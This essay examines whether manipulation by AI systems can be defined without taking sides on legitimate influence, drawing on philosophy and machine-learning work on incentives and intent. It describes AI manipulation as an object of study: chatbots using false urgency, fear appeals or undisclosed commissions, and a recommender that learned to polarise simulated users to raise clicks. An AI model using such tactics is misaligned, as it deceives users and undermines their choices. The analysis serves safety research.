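# Can AI manipulation be defined without taking sides on what influence is legitimate?

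## What a neutral definition of manipulation would be

Manipulation is a way of getting other people to believe, want, feel or do something. Most people disapprove of it and can easily give examples, such as guilt trips, flattery with a purpose, and a salesman's false urgency. Saying what the examples have in common is much harder. According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the word's first recorded English use for the psychological steering of other people dates from 1828, and philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s.

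The problem has become a practical one now that chatbots advise people on money, health and politics. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that categories philosophers once reserved for persons, including manipulation, can now apply to AI systems themselves. Developers would like their systems to persuade without manipulating, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A neutral definition would make that distinction without first taking sides on how people may properly influence one another.

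It matters whether manipulation can be defined neutrally because the same definition determines what developers train out of their models, what evaluators count when they test them, and what regulators forbid. If the definition contains a disputed view of proper influence, all three groups will apply that view.

### Between rational persuasion and coercion

Influence, in the widest sense, is any effect one party has on what another believes, wants, feels or does. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion uses evidence and argument that the other person can weigh, while coercion uses threat or force that leaves the person no acceptable alternative. A doctor who takes a patient through the trial results for a drug is persuading rationally, and one who forces the patient to take it is coercing. A third doctor might make it clear that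 a refusal will upset her, and the patient, a little intimidated, might give in. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used this case in their 1986 book on informed consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) quotes it as an early example of influence that falls between persuasion and coercion.

Usage of "persuasion" varies a little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, applies the word to any influence directed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, and so treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. It still uses "rational persuasion" in the philosophers' sense.

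Cohen gives good reasons not to define manipulation by its degree of pressure, as involving more than rational persuasion and less than coercion. A rich man's offer of a million dollars for your shoes may well be harder to refuse than a gang member's threat to beat you up unless you hand them over, yet people call only the threat coercive. Many manipulations involve no pressure at all, such as mentioning an option first because the order of a list sways the choice. Manipulation also can't be defined as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Smiling at a clerk or dressing well for a job interview is neither, and hardly anyone would call it manipulative. Placing manipulation between persuasion and coercion therefore locates it roughly but doesn't define it.

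### Two questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer: which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. People easily confuse the two. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), complain that writers on technology sometimes assume that anything manipulative is morally problematic.

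A stock case shows why whether an act is manipulative and whether it is justified need separate answers. An interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Most people would say that this is manipulation and that it is justified. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act, even when something weightier, such as saving a city, counts in the act's favor. Others think there is only a presumption against manipulation, which can disappear altogether, as when a playwright manipulates an audience's feelings. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. The main attraction of a neutral definition is that all of these people could, in principle, agree on which acts are manipulative while disagreeing about when, if ever, manipulation is wrong.

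The two answers do constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that it is always wrong. Then the smile at the clerk is wrong too. Few people will accept that, so either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong has to change.

Some AI researchers have adopted this separation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) classifies emotional influence by chatbots in two stages, first by whether it is manipulation and then by whether it is right or wrong, which depends partly on whether it benefits the user or serves some competing incentive. Akbulut and colleagues instead use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. They hold that manipulation always does process harm (harm done by the way a person is influenced) because it subverts the person's reasoning. It may or may not also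 lead to outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. This is a reasonable choice for a safety test, where the aim is to catch the model's behaviour, but it rules out harmless manipulation by definition.

### Four criteria and one smoker

Most proposals for identifying manipulation draw on four criteria:

- **Bypassing rational agency:** the influence works around the person's ability to weigh reasons.
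- **Exploiting biases:** it works because human judgement errs in predictable ways, as when patients choose an operation more readily on hearing of 90% survival than of 10% deaths.
- **Hidden intent:** the person does not know what the influencer is really after.
- **Harm to interests:** it leaves the person worse off, or is likely to.

Working definitions tend to mix several criteria. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, combines exploited vulnerabilities, obscured intentions and bypassed scrutiny, while the European Union's AI Act emphasizes harm. A mixed definition covers more cases, but it leaves open whether an influence that meets only one criterion counts as manipulation, and in practice many influences meet only one.

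For example, a health chatbot with data showing that its user smokes could send one of four messages urging the user to join a stop-smoking course.

1. It gives relevant, balanced statistics: how many people stop with the course, how many stop without it, and how many start again.
2. It tells a true and frightening story about a smoker's death. The story adds no information to what the user already knows about the risks.
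3. It announces that enrolment closes tonight. There is no such deadline.
4. It gives facts that are all true but selected to favour the course, while the company that operates the assistant earns an undisclosed fee for every sign-up.

The smoker and the course are the same each time. Smoking is a useful example because nearly everyone thinks quitting is good for the smoker, so people who disagree about the messages mostly disagree about the means.

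Both literatures already discuss messages of this sort. Akbulut and colleagues used an automated judge to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency, in conversations about public policy. The model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, produced at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given a covert goal but no such instruction. Appeals to fear were among the most frequent cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia, however, gives graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking as an example of influence that is not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. An evaluator who took that view of fear would use a shorter list of cues and probably report lower percentages for the same conversations.

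### Moralised and norm-laden definitions

The simplest way to build a moral view into a definition is to put it in the wording. The philosopher Allen Wood's model is the definition of murder as "wrongful homicide". One must decide that a killing was wrongful before calling it murder, so the word does not help one decide. "Manipulation is wrongful influence" works the same way. Definitions of this kind are called moralised, and they could not help two people settle a disagreement about the frightening story.

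Few philosophers favour moralised definitions of manipulation. Wood wants "manipulation" to refer to facts about a situation that could serve as reasons for condemning it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) argue in *Online manipulation* that calling social media manipulative seems to explain what is wrong with it, but if "manipulative" only meant "wrong", it would just repeat the complaint. They also cite Wood's example of a politician whom we might well applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security.

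These arguments are strong against the bare formula but weaker against the view that "manipulation" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "kind" does. A thick word still carries descriptive information, and defenders of this view can say that the politician did something slightly bad for a good enough reason.

Norm-laden definitions are far more common. They never mention wrongness but still rely on a standard, such as what counts as a good reason or a fitting emotion. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), for example, defines manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. One could accept this and still think that manipulating the terrorist was right. But to apply it to a chatbot talking to a smoker, somebody has to decide what respect for that capacity requires. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has elsewhere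 defined manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection, and Cohen remarks that what is sufficient reflects prevailing norms rather than a standard fixed in advance.

Some writers draw the boundary differently. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, for instance, calls any account of coercion "moralized" if applying it requires a prior normative judgement, which would include many norm-laden definitions too. The narrower use of the term is more helpful here, because relying on a norm isn't necessarily a defect. The rules of arithmetic are norms, and a definition that relied on nothing more contentious would be uncontroversial. Relying on a norm becomes a problem when the people using the definition don't share that norm.

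### Three senses of "neutral"

"Neutral" can mean at least three things. A definition is neutral in wording if it contains no value terms, such as "wrongful" or "unfair". It is neutral in use if people can apply it to cases without making value judgements. It is neutral in acceptance if people with different values can accept it. There may be no definition that is neutral in all three ways and still picks out the right cases. In algorithmic fairness, for comparison, researchers have proved that several attractive requirements cannot all be met together.

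A definition can be neutral in some senses but not others. For example, a toy definition might call a message manipulative if and only if it contains a false statement. This definition is neutral in wording because it uses no value terms, and close to neutral in use because checking a statement is mostly a factual matter. But it is not neutral in acceptance, since anyone who thinks that one person can wrong another by a careful choice of truths will reject it.

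By contrast, people can agree to define manipulation as "wrongful influence" while disagreeing about which influence is wrongful. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) describes two camps that both condemn manipulation. Kantians object that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Welfarists, who judge by how well people's lives go, object that it replaces people's choices with those of outsiders, who know less about their lives. The two camps could accept the same definition and still classify the smoker's four messages differently.

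A definition can avoid moral terms and still require a moral judgment to apply. This is harder to spot than a moral term in the wording, and the standard example comes from the literature on coercion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry recounts, Robert Nozick proposed in 1969 to distinguish threats from offers using a baseline. A threat makes the person worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". None of those words looks like a moral one. Nozick then considers a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but if the baseline is what ought to happen, it is a threat and the slave who complies is coerced. "Expected" can mean predicted or owed, and whoever applies the test has to choose. Nozick used whichever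 baseline the slave would prefer, but someone could dispute that choice too. A definition of AI manipulation whose baseline is the user's situation without the system's influence will require the same kind of choice whenever it is unclear what that situation should include.

A definition can also contain value terms that the test for it leaves out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a safety evaluation, defines persuasion and manipulation together as significant shifts of opinion, especially ones achieved by "non-transparent or unfair" means and often against the target's best interests. "Unfair" and "best interests" are both value terms, but the test measures only how far opinions move. In an experiment on reversing attitudes, six models had successful persuasion rates from 82.2% to 98.8%, and counting these successes required no value judgement. However, this neutrality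 comes from leaving out the part of the definition that was supposed to separate manipulation from other influence. A smoker who changed their mind after reading balanced statistics would count the same as one who was rushed by a false deadline.

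## Defining manipulation as hidden influence or bypassed reasoning

Allen Wood's 2014 case for defining manipulation by facts rests on his view of moral argument. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Wood says that people who argue about an act should identify objective facts that give good reasons for condemning or approving it, rather than only voice approval or disapproval. He says words like "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation" are most useful when they refer to such facts. If "manipulation" means influence the target is unaware of, two people who disagree about the chatbot that invents an enrolment deadline can find out what the smoker knew and then argue about how much it matters.

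In *On the concept of political manipulation*, the political theorist Gregory Whitfield (2022) applies the same idea to politics. The paper's cases include a lobbying group that prints marketing material to look like a utility bill, a voter who misreports her preferences on a ranked ballot to get a better result, and a committee that redraws an electoral map to isolate the opposition's supporters. Whitfield expects readers to disagree about which of these are legitimate, but argues that they can still recognise them as acts of one kind. If that is right, a definition could be neutral in acceptance as well as in wording. The difficulty is choosing which facts the definition should rest on. Philosophers have tried what the target knows, what the influencer intends, how much the target would lose by refusing, and which mental processes the influence works through.

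### Influence the target does not notice

Alan Ware, another political theorist, made an early proposal in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981). He held that an influence is manipulation only if the target does not know of it or does not understand how it affects his choices. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the best-known recent version, defines manipulation as hidden influence and contrasts it with persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. On this view, a manipulated person doesn't fully know why they acted, unlike someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint. That would explain why people who later find out they were manipulated say they feel like puppets.

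Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give two examples in which you love martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, some friends parade the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. In the second, different friends, who know that you worry about your weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. On their account, only the second group of friends manipulated you, even though you made what you yourself regard as the better decision. The account depends on whether you were aware of the influence and ignores whether your decision was good or even rational. (Wood, by contrast, thinks that manipulation circumvents or subverts rational decision-making.) Leaving out those questions is attractive in a neutral definition, because people can agree on whether you knew about your friends' plan without agreeing about alcohol or about what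 it is to be rational.

Ware's version depends partly on a moral judgment. A reply to Ware, *Manipulating Manipulation* (1982), reports that on his account manipulation occurs only when some specified person is both causally and morally responsible for the change in the target's wants. Nobody can establish moral responsibility by observation alone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead require that the influencer intend the influence to be hidden. This intention is a psychological fact, though it is hard to establish for an AI system.

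The more familiar objection is that people often manipulate others in plain view. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see what Mike is doing. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds a digital case in which a woman who works in online marketing, and has no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that somebody hopes to make money from it, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

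Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that such open influence isn't manipulation. If Janice can't resist the guilt, Mike has coerced her. If she can resist and doesn't, she has made her own decision, though for bad reasons. Ware makes a similar point about parents who give in to a cunning child while complaining that the child knows how to manipulate them. The child may have blackmailed them, but they understood what was going on and can't use manipulation as an excuse.

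Calling these cases coercion has strange results, several of which Cohen (2023) describes in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*. Coercion normally excuses people, so an unfaithful spouse could escape all blame by proving that the seduction was obvious. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors, who know why the representatives are there and still prescribe more of the drugs. It would be absurd to say that the companies coerced the doctors. Cohen and Ware agree that a person who sees through an influence remains responsible for giving in. Ware infers that the influence wasn't manipulation, because he takes manipulation to reduce responsibility, while Cohen infers that it wasn't coercion.

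These examples don't address the other half of the reply, that the doctors merely acted on bad reasons. That position is consistent, but it puts a guilt trip in the same class as an honest but weak argument, and most people who complain of guilt trips are complaining about something more specific. Klenk notes that Wood finds it more appalling than reassuring that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them. On the hidden-influence view, Wood would have misunderstood the word "manipulation".

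Klenk also objects, without relying on intuitions about guilt trips, that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the target's alertness or luck. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer notices, the view implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place and will tempt governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

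This objection is weaker than the counterexamples. Deception also depends on the target, since a lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, and few people find that puzzling or conclude that liars should go unpunished. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum make the same comparison, and for practical purposes they switch from manipulation to "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This covers the failed salesman, but people can disagree about what a reasonable person should expect.

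### Hidden intent and open pressure

Perhaps influence can be open and still manipulative, as long as the intention behind it is hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad argued in 2019 that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Iago, for example, poses as Othello's friend while wanting to destroy him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a target who mistakes the influencer's purpose may see no need to scrutinise what the influencer says. But concealing an intention isn't enough to make someone a manipulator. As Cohen remarks, a shopper who doesn't tell the vendor what a purchase is for has not manipulated the vendor.

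Nagging is again a problem, because when a teenager nags for a new phone, everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants. Belohrad answers that the target may see through the manipulator, but the manipulator can't be fully explicit and still succeed. Saying "I am now going to make you feel guilty so that you'll cancel your trip" would probably spoil the effect. Cohen replies that the guilt-inducing behaviour is what influences the target, and it can succeed even when the target knows exactly what it is for. In studies of open-label placebos, the pills help even though doctors tell patients that they are placebos. It is debatable whether this is manipulation in the relevant sense, since it looks more like treatment with the patient's consent, but it does show that an influence that bypasses reasoning can still work when it is disclosed.

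Whitfield's more flexible definition refers to methods that "obscure and render deniable" the influencer's intentions. The target may guess what is going on, provided that the influencer could plausibly deny it. This condition fits some political speech very well, such as the dogwhistle, a coded remark that part of an audience understands and the speaker can disown. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that the cover such devices provide helps explain why manipulative political speech has become more common. The condition is a poor fit for nagging, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when the people using them could deny what they want. The definition must also specify who has to find the denial plausible. A remark that seems innocent to one audience may be transparent to another, so the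 test needs either a particular audience or a standard of how suspicious a listener should be.

Accounts based on pressure start from the cases that the hidden-influence definition misses. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their example, a doctor gets her way by letting the patient know that she'll be upset otherwise. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also openly make refusal unpleasant. But defining manipulation as pressure leaves out covert cases such as the articles about calories, which put no pressure on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore interprets most writers in this group as claiming only that non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation, not that all manipulation involves it.

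Even that more modest claim has difficulties. Suppose your friend is thinking of moving abroad and you tell her you'll miss her. *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis on the subject, gives this as an example of persuasion, since it offers her a reason to stay. Yet it also makes leaving more painful, as Mike's warning does for Janice, and both statements may be sincere. The difference could be that Mike presses harder or repeats himself all weekend, but a good friend might also plead for a whole weekend. The cases seem to differ in whether the guilt is proportionate and whether a parent's fear should have that much weight in an adult's travel plans, and measuring pressure won't answer either question.

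An obvious remedy is to join the two accounts with an "or". Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that an "or" doesn't explain what the two kinds have in common. That may not matter much here, since a safety evaluator can use two factual conditions as easily as one, even if they share no essence. The more serious problem is that the combined definition counts as manipulation every innocent case that either account does, including the friend who says that she'll be missed.

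### Bypassed reasoning

Many writers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. It is hard to say what "bypass" means, though the description can sound like a plain claim about psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a dilemma in three steps.

Read literally, the definition covers only influence that produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would qualify if they worked as people popularly imagine, which they almost certainly don't. Ordinary manipulation doesn't qualify. Janice still deliberates about her trip, and guilt is one of the things she weighs. Lies don't qualify either. In an example from *Manipulation and Influence*, a ticket seller takes revenge on a rude businessman by sending him to the wrong platform. The businessman reasons correctly from a false premise, and the plan depends on his doing so. Jongepier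 and Klenk discuss a harder case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. If this is manipulation, it doesn't bypass the voters' reasoning.

On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reason whenever it works by non-rational means. This definition covers guilt trips, but it also covers much that seems innocent. One example is dressing well for an interview, since one day's clothes are weak evidence of what someone is like at work the rest of the year. Another is appealing to the Golden Rule, which involves asking others to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end and often relies on feelings more than on facts.

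One response is to accept that these are manipulation but say they are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that one would then still need to know what separates harmless manipulation from the wrongful kind. This objection doesn't rule out a neutral definition, which is meant to leave the moral question for later. In practice, though, a developer who trained a model not to manipulate in this wide sense would also be training it not to use encouragement or tact, and would still have to decide which non-rational influences to permit.

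The remaining option is to widen the idea of reason so that some emotional appeals count as rational. There is a good case for this anyway, since anger is a sensible response to injustice, and fear is a sensible response to a serious diagnosis. But the definition then has to separate fitting appeals to emotion from unfitting ones, which is nearly the same question that "bypassing reason" was supposed to answer. Accounts of manipulation as trickery, or as a failure to track reasons, address that question directly.

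Experiments can show that a message worked through fear, but not whether fear was out of place. They could identify manipulation if it were simply influence through certain psychological mechanisms. Cass Sunstein explains his definition of manipulation with the distinction between System 1, which is fast and instinctive, and System 2, which calculates. For example, a perfume advertisement that shows only beautiful people living in luxury appeals to System 1 alone. However, philosophers who have studied nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people without forcing them) have not agreed on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk give a reason to doubt that they will: no processing route is always bad, because love and anger can bypass deliberation and still be good responses to the world.

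Sunstein counts influence as manipulative if it fails to engage the target's reflection "sufficiently", even if it doesn't bypass reflection completely. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum show how that word can make it hard to separate identifying manipulation from evaluating it. Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper to save the victim might be justified. But if "sufficiently" means as much as the influencer ought to engage the target's reflection, then rescuers who were justified in tricking the kidnapper engaged his reflection sufficiently and did not manipulate him. The definition would then exclude the justified manipulation that Sunstein wanted to allow for. Sunstein could avoid this by setting the required amount of reflection independently of what is justified, but he would then need some other ground for choosing that amount.

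### What a person has to know

The hidden-influence account avoids these problems about reason, so it remains the most promising of the factual accounts despite the problem of guilt trips. But what it counts as manipulation depends on what has to be hidden. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also disclose the psychological mechanisms that make them effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that it need not, because the average person can roughly tell that health officials want people to stop smoking and are using information, fear and disgust to get them to do so. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would be hidden and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

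A person might not know at least four things: that somebody is influencing them, by what method, to what end, and who profits. In the bribery story the packets haven't changed, so smokers still know that somebody is trying to influence them and understand the method as well as before. They also know that the immediate aim is to make them stop smoking. They are wrong only about the further aim and who profits from it. If knowing about the attempt were enough to rule out manipulation, the bribery would not count as manipulation. If people also had to understand the method in detail, the honest warnings would count too, since few smokers could explain why a photograph of a diseased lung affects them more than a percentage.

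Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum distinguish hidden influences from others by saying that they undermine "usually reliable assumptions". If this is a statistical claim, a survey could establish what people assume, but the result would change with the public's cynicism. Jongepier and Klenk wonder whether internet users, after years of scandals, really don't know that Netflix's auto-play and Facebook's newsfeed manipulate them. If everybody came to assume that chatbots earn commissions, an undisclosed commission would no longer count as hidden, and the companies that had made the practice notorious would no longer count as manipulating anyone by it. The phrase could also refer to what people are entitled to assume. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum lean this way when they write that people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is secretly meddling in their decisions. Nozick's "expected course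 of events" was ambiguous in the same way.

If an influence counts as hidden whenever the person lacks any of the four pieces of knowledge, then nearly all influence is manipulation. If the person must lack all four, the case of the bribed officials no longer counts. A definition between these extremes has to specify which kinds of ignorance matter, and it is hard to see how to do that without some view of how much candour people owe one another. Applying the test afterwards is much closer to a factual matter. An evaluator could ask users, at the end of a conversation, whether they knew that the company earned a fee. Two evaluators who disagreed about the ethics of advertising would get the same answers, which they could not expect if they were testing for "wrongful influence".

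The four messages to the smoker show how much depends on the choice of definition. The balanced statistics don't seem manipulative on any account, unless the smoker has to know the method and "method" includes the data that led the chatbot to bring up smoking. The smoker can see what the frightening story is for and roughly how it works, so it isn't hidden influence, and it adds no penalty for refusing. It bypasses reason on the loose reading but not on the literal one, and on the repaired reading the answer depends on whether that much fear suits the danger. The false deadline is the easiest to condemn, because the smoker doesn't know that the urgency is invented and also feels pressed. But it doesn't literally bypass reasoning, because hurrying is a sensible response to a deadline. The selected facts put no pressure on the smoker and give real reasons to enrol. They count as hidden influence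 if the smoker has to know about the selection or the fee, and as hidden intent if the company is really after the fee while the chatbot presents itself as a disinterested adviser. If the smoker only has to know that the chatbot wants them to take the course, the company has hidden nothing, because the smoker already knows that.

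## Technical definitions from machine learning

Engineers can only train a system against something a program can compute, so machine learning researchers have a practical reason to want a formal definition of manipulation. Some also hope that a formal definition will let them avoid arguments about values. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call it an "unenviable task" to write down which user preferences are desirable. They would rather ensure that a recommender system, the software that chooses what appears in a user's feed, has no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences, so that nobody has to decide which preferences are right. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, similarly want designers to be able to discourage any strategy that relies on manipulating preferences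 without having to foresee the strategy.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed proposals of this kind, concentrating on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They describe the possible definitions using four axes:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people in a certain way increases the reward that the system receives in training.
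- **Intent:** whether the system acts on such an incentive reliably, through something like planning, and not by chance.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

A system's incentives and intent can differ. A system with too little data or capacity may never learn a strategy that would increase its reward. A language model can also reproduce manipulative passages from its training text even though doing so earns it no reward.

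To define covert influence, whether by machines or people, we have to say what the person must be unaware of. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think no answer will suit every context. Surveys about AI systems are also unreliable, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a system changed their behaviour, and even the designers may not know what the system does. The post *reward hacking from a causal perspective* mentions the definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and counts appeals to biases and emotions as covert. A reader objected that anything could appeal to the biases and emotions of the wrong person, so an engineer would have nothing definite to train against. Technical work on the other three axes is more developed.

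### Incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It marks the system's decision, the utility the system is trained to maximise, and any relevant variables between them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts it shows to clicks, since some posts are more interesting than others. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to clicks.

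The diagram helps to identify what they call an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has such an incentive over a variable if influencing that variable makes a difference to how much utility it gets. In symbols, the condition for a variable *X* is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where *U* is the utility and *X_d* is the value that *X* would have taken if the system had made some other decision *d*. Everything else stays as the system's best policy makes it, and the inequality has to hold for every optimal policy.

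Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose a recommender can show a varied feed, which leaves the user's opinions alone, or an outraged feed, which hardens them. The user's clicks per ten posts depend on both the feed and the opinions:

| Feed | Clicks with original opinions | Clicks with hardened opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 5 | 3 |
| Outraged | 4 | 7 |

The varied feed gets 5 clicks and the outraged feed gets 7, so the system will choose the outraged feed. If the user saw the outraged feed but held the opinions that the varied feed would have produced, clicks would fall from 7 to 4. The system has a control incentive over opinions because the feed's effect on them changes the number of clicks.

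Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. An engineer can therefore check for one without knowing any of the numbers. To remove the incentive, they suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the example, the varied feed would then score 5 and the outraged feed 4, so the system would choose the varied one. The system might still change opinions as a side effect, but this would not increase its reward.

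In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on simulated users with Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often.

Nothing so far requires judging any opinion good or bad, but deciding which control incentives to object to is a value choice. In the recommender's diagram, clicks also lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the system has a control incentive over them. Everitt and colleagues want to keep that incentive because it makes the system show people things they like. They remove the incentive over opinions because the designers in their example do not want the system to manipulate opinions. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics,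 and people could contest it.

Drawing the arrows correctly is a hard, mostly technical problem, but choosing the nodes is less clearly technical. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a person's preferences are difficult to separate cleanly from their beliefs. A designer who splits the "opinions" node into "knowledge of the facts" and "political attitudes", and protects only the attitudes, has taken a view on what counts as informing someone.

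### Intent without a mind

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from control over something. Formal definitions of intention require only a set of possible actions, a model of what those actions cause, and some ranking of the results, and they imply nothing about consciousness.

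*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives three conditions for an intended action: the agent performed it, had an alternative, and expected it to be at least as good as any alternative. The agent also intended a particular result if some other action would have been at least as good had that result been guaranteed whatever the agent did. The full definition uses the smallest set of results that passes this test. In one of the paper's examples, Louis bombs a lunch table to kill a cousin who stands between him and an inheritance, and the bomb also endangers the cousin's companion. Louis intended to kill the cousin, because he would have had no reason to plant the bomb if the cousin had been certain to die anyway. He did not intend to kill the companion, because he would still have planted the bomb if only the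 companion had been certain to die.

The result of the test depends on which alternatives one considers, and considering all of them can give odd results. A philanthropist who funds five schools and four clinics would count as intending to help only the schools if the other programme offered two schools and five clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the person applying the definition choose a "reference set" of alternatives. Often it contains only doing nothing, but they say it may also need to include what society views as the moral choice. Suppose someone saves George when they could have saved both Tom and Jim by ruining their own new shoes. If the only alternative in the set is doing nothing, they intended to save George, and the shoes are irrelevant. If the set includes saving Tom and Jim, they also intended to spare the shoes.

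The choice of reference set also affects whether the health chatbot counts as intending to keep a smoker ignorant. Suppose the chatbot's objective is sign-ups for a stop-smoking course, and it sends only the facts that favour the course to a smoker who doesn't know how many people start smoking again afterwards. If the only alternative in the set is silence, the chatbot did not intend the smoker to remain ignorant of the relapses, because silence would have won no sign-up even if that ignorance had been guaranteed. If the set includes balanced statistics, the chatbot did intend it, because those statistics would have worked just as well on a smoker who was certain to remain ignorant of the relapses. A chatbot has too many possible messages to consider them all, so someone has to choose which to include. Including the balanced statistics is natural if one thinks a health adviser has a duty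 to give people all the relevant facts, but that is a contestable view about proper influence.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be implicit, in which case the algorithm need only have foreseen that some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by arguing that courts already do the same, since they can't observe a defendant's thoughts either. The definition also covers the necessary means to an intended end. A separate category, oblique intent, covers side effects that the algorithm considers almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money.

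Oblique intent, which covers side effects foreseen as almost certain, matters for recommenders. Suppose a recommender predicts that its most popular posts will almost certainly harden users' opinions, but the hardening itself brings no clicks. A narrow definition of intent would class the hardening as an unintended side effect. Ashton warns in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) that narrow definitions can excuse unacceptable outcomes in this way.

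Finding out what a system foresees is a technical problem, and a severe one for language models because evaluators cannot directly read their models of the world. The level of intent required for manipulation is contestable. Criminal law requires different levels of intent for different crimes, and legal systems differ even on similar conduct. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom.

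### A definition for language agents

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the difficulty by leaving intent out. On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from the agent and then responds in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of three reasons:

1. the communication has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
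2. the human has adopted a faulty mental state;
3. the human is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

Benefit to the agent means a better score on its objective, such as higher reward. This clause separates manipulation from error, and applying it is a technical matter. But the clause can miss a model that copies manipulative talk from its training data, because that model may gain nothing from the user's response. Carroll, Chan and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to examine the whole training set-up, not only the objective.

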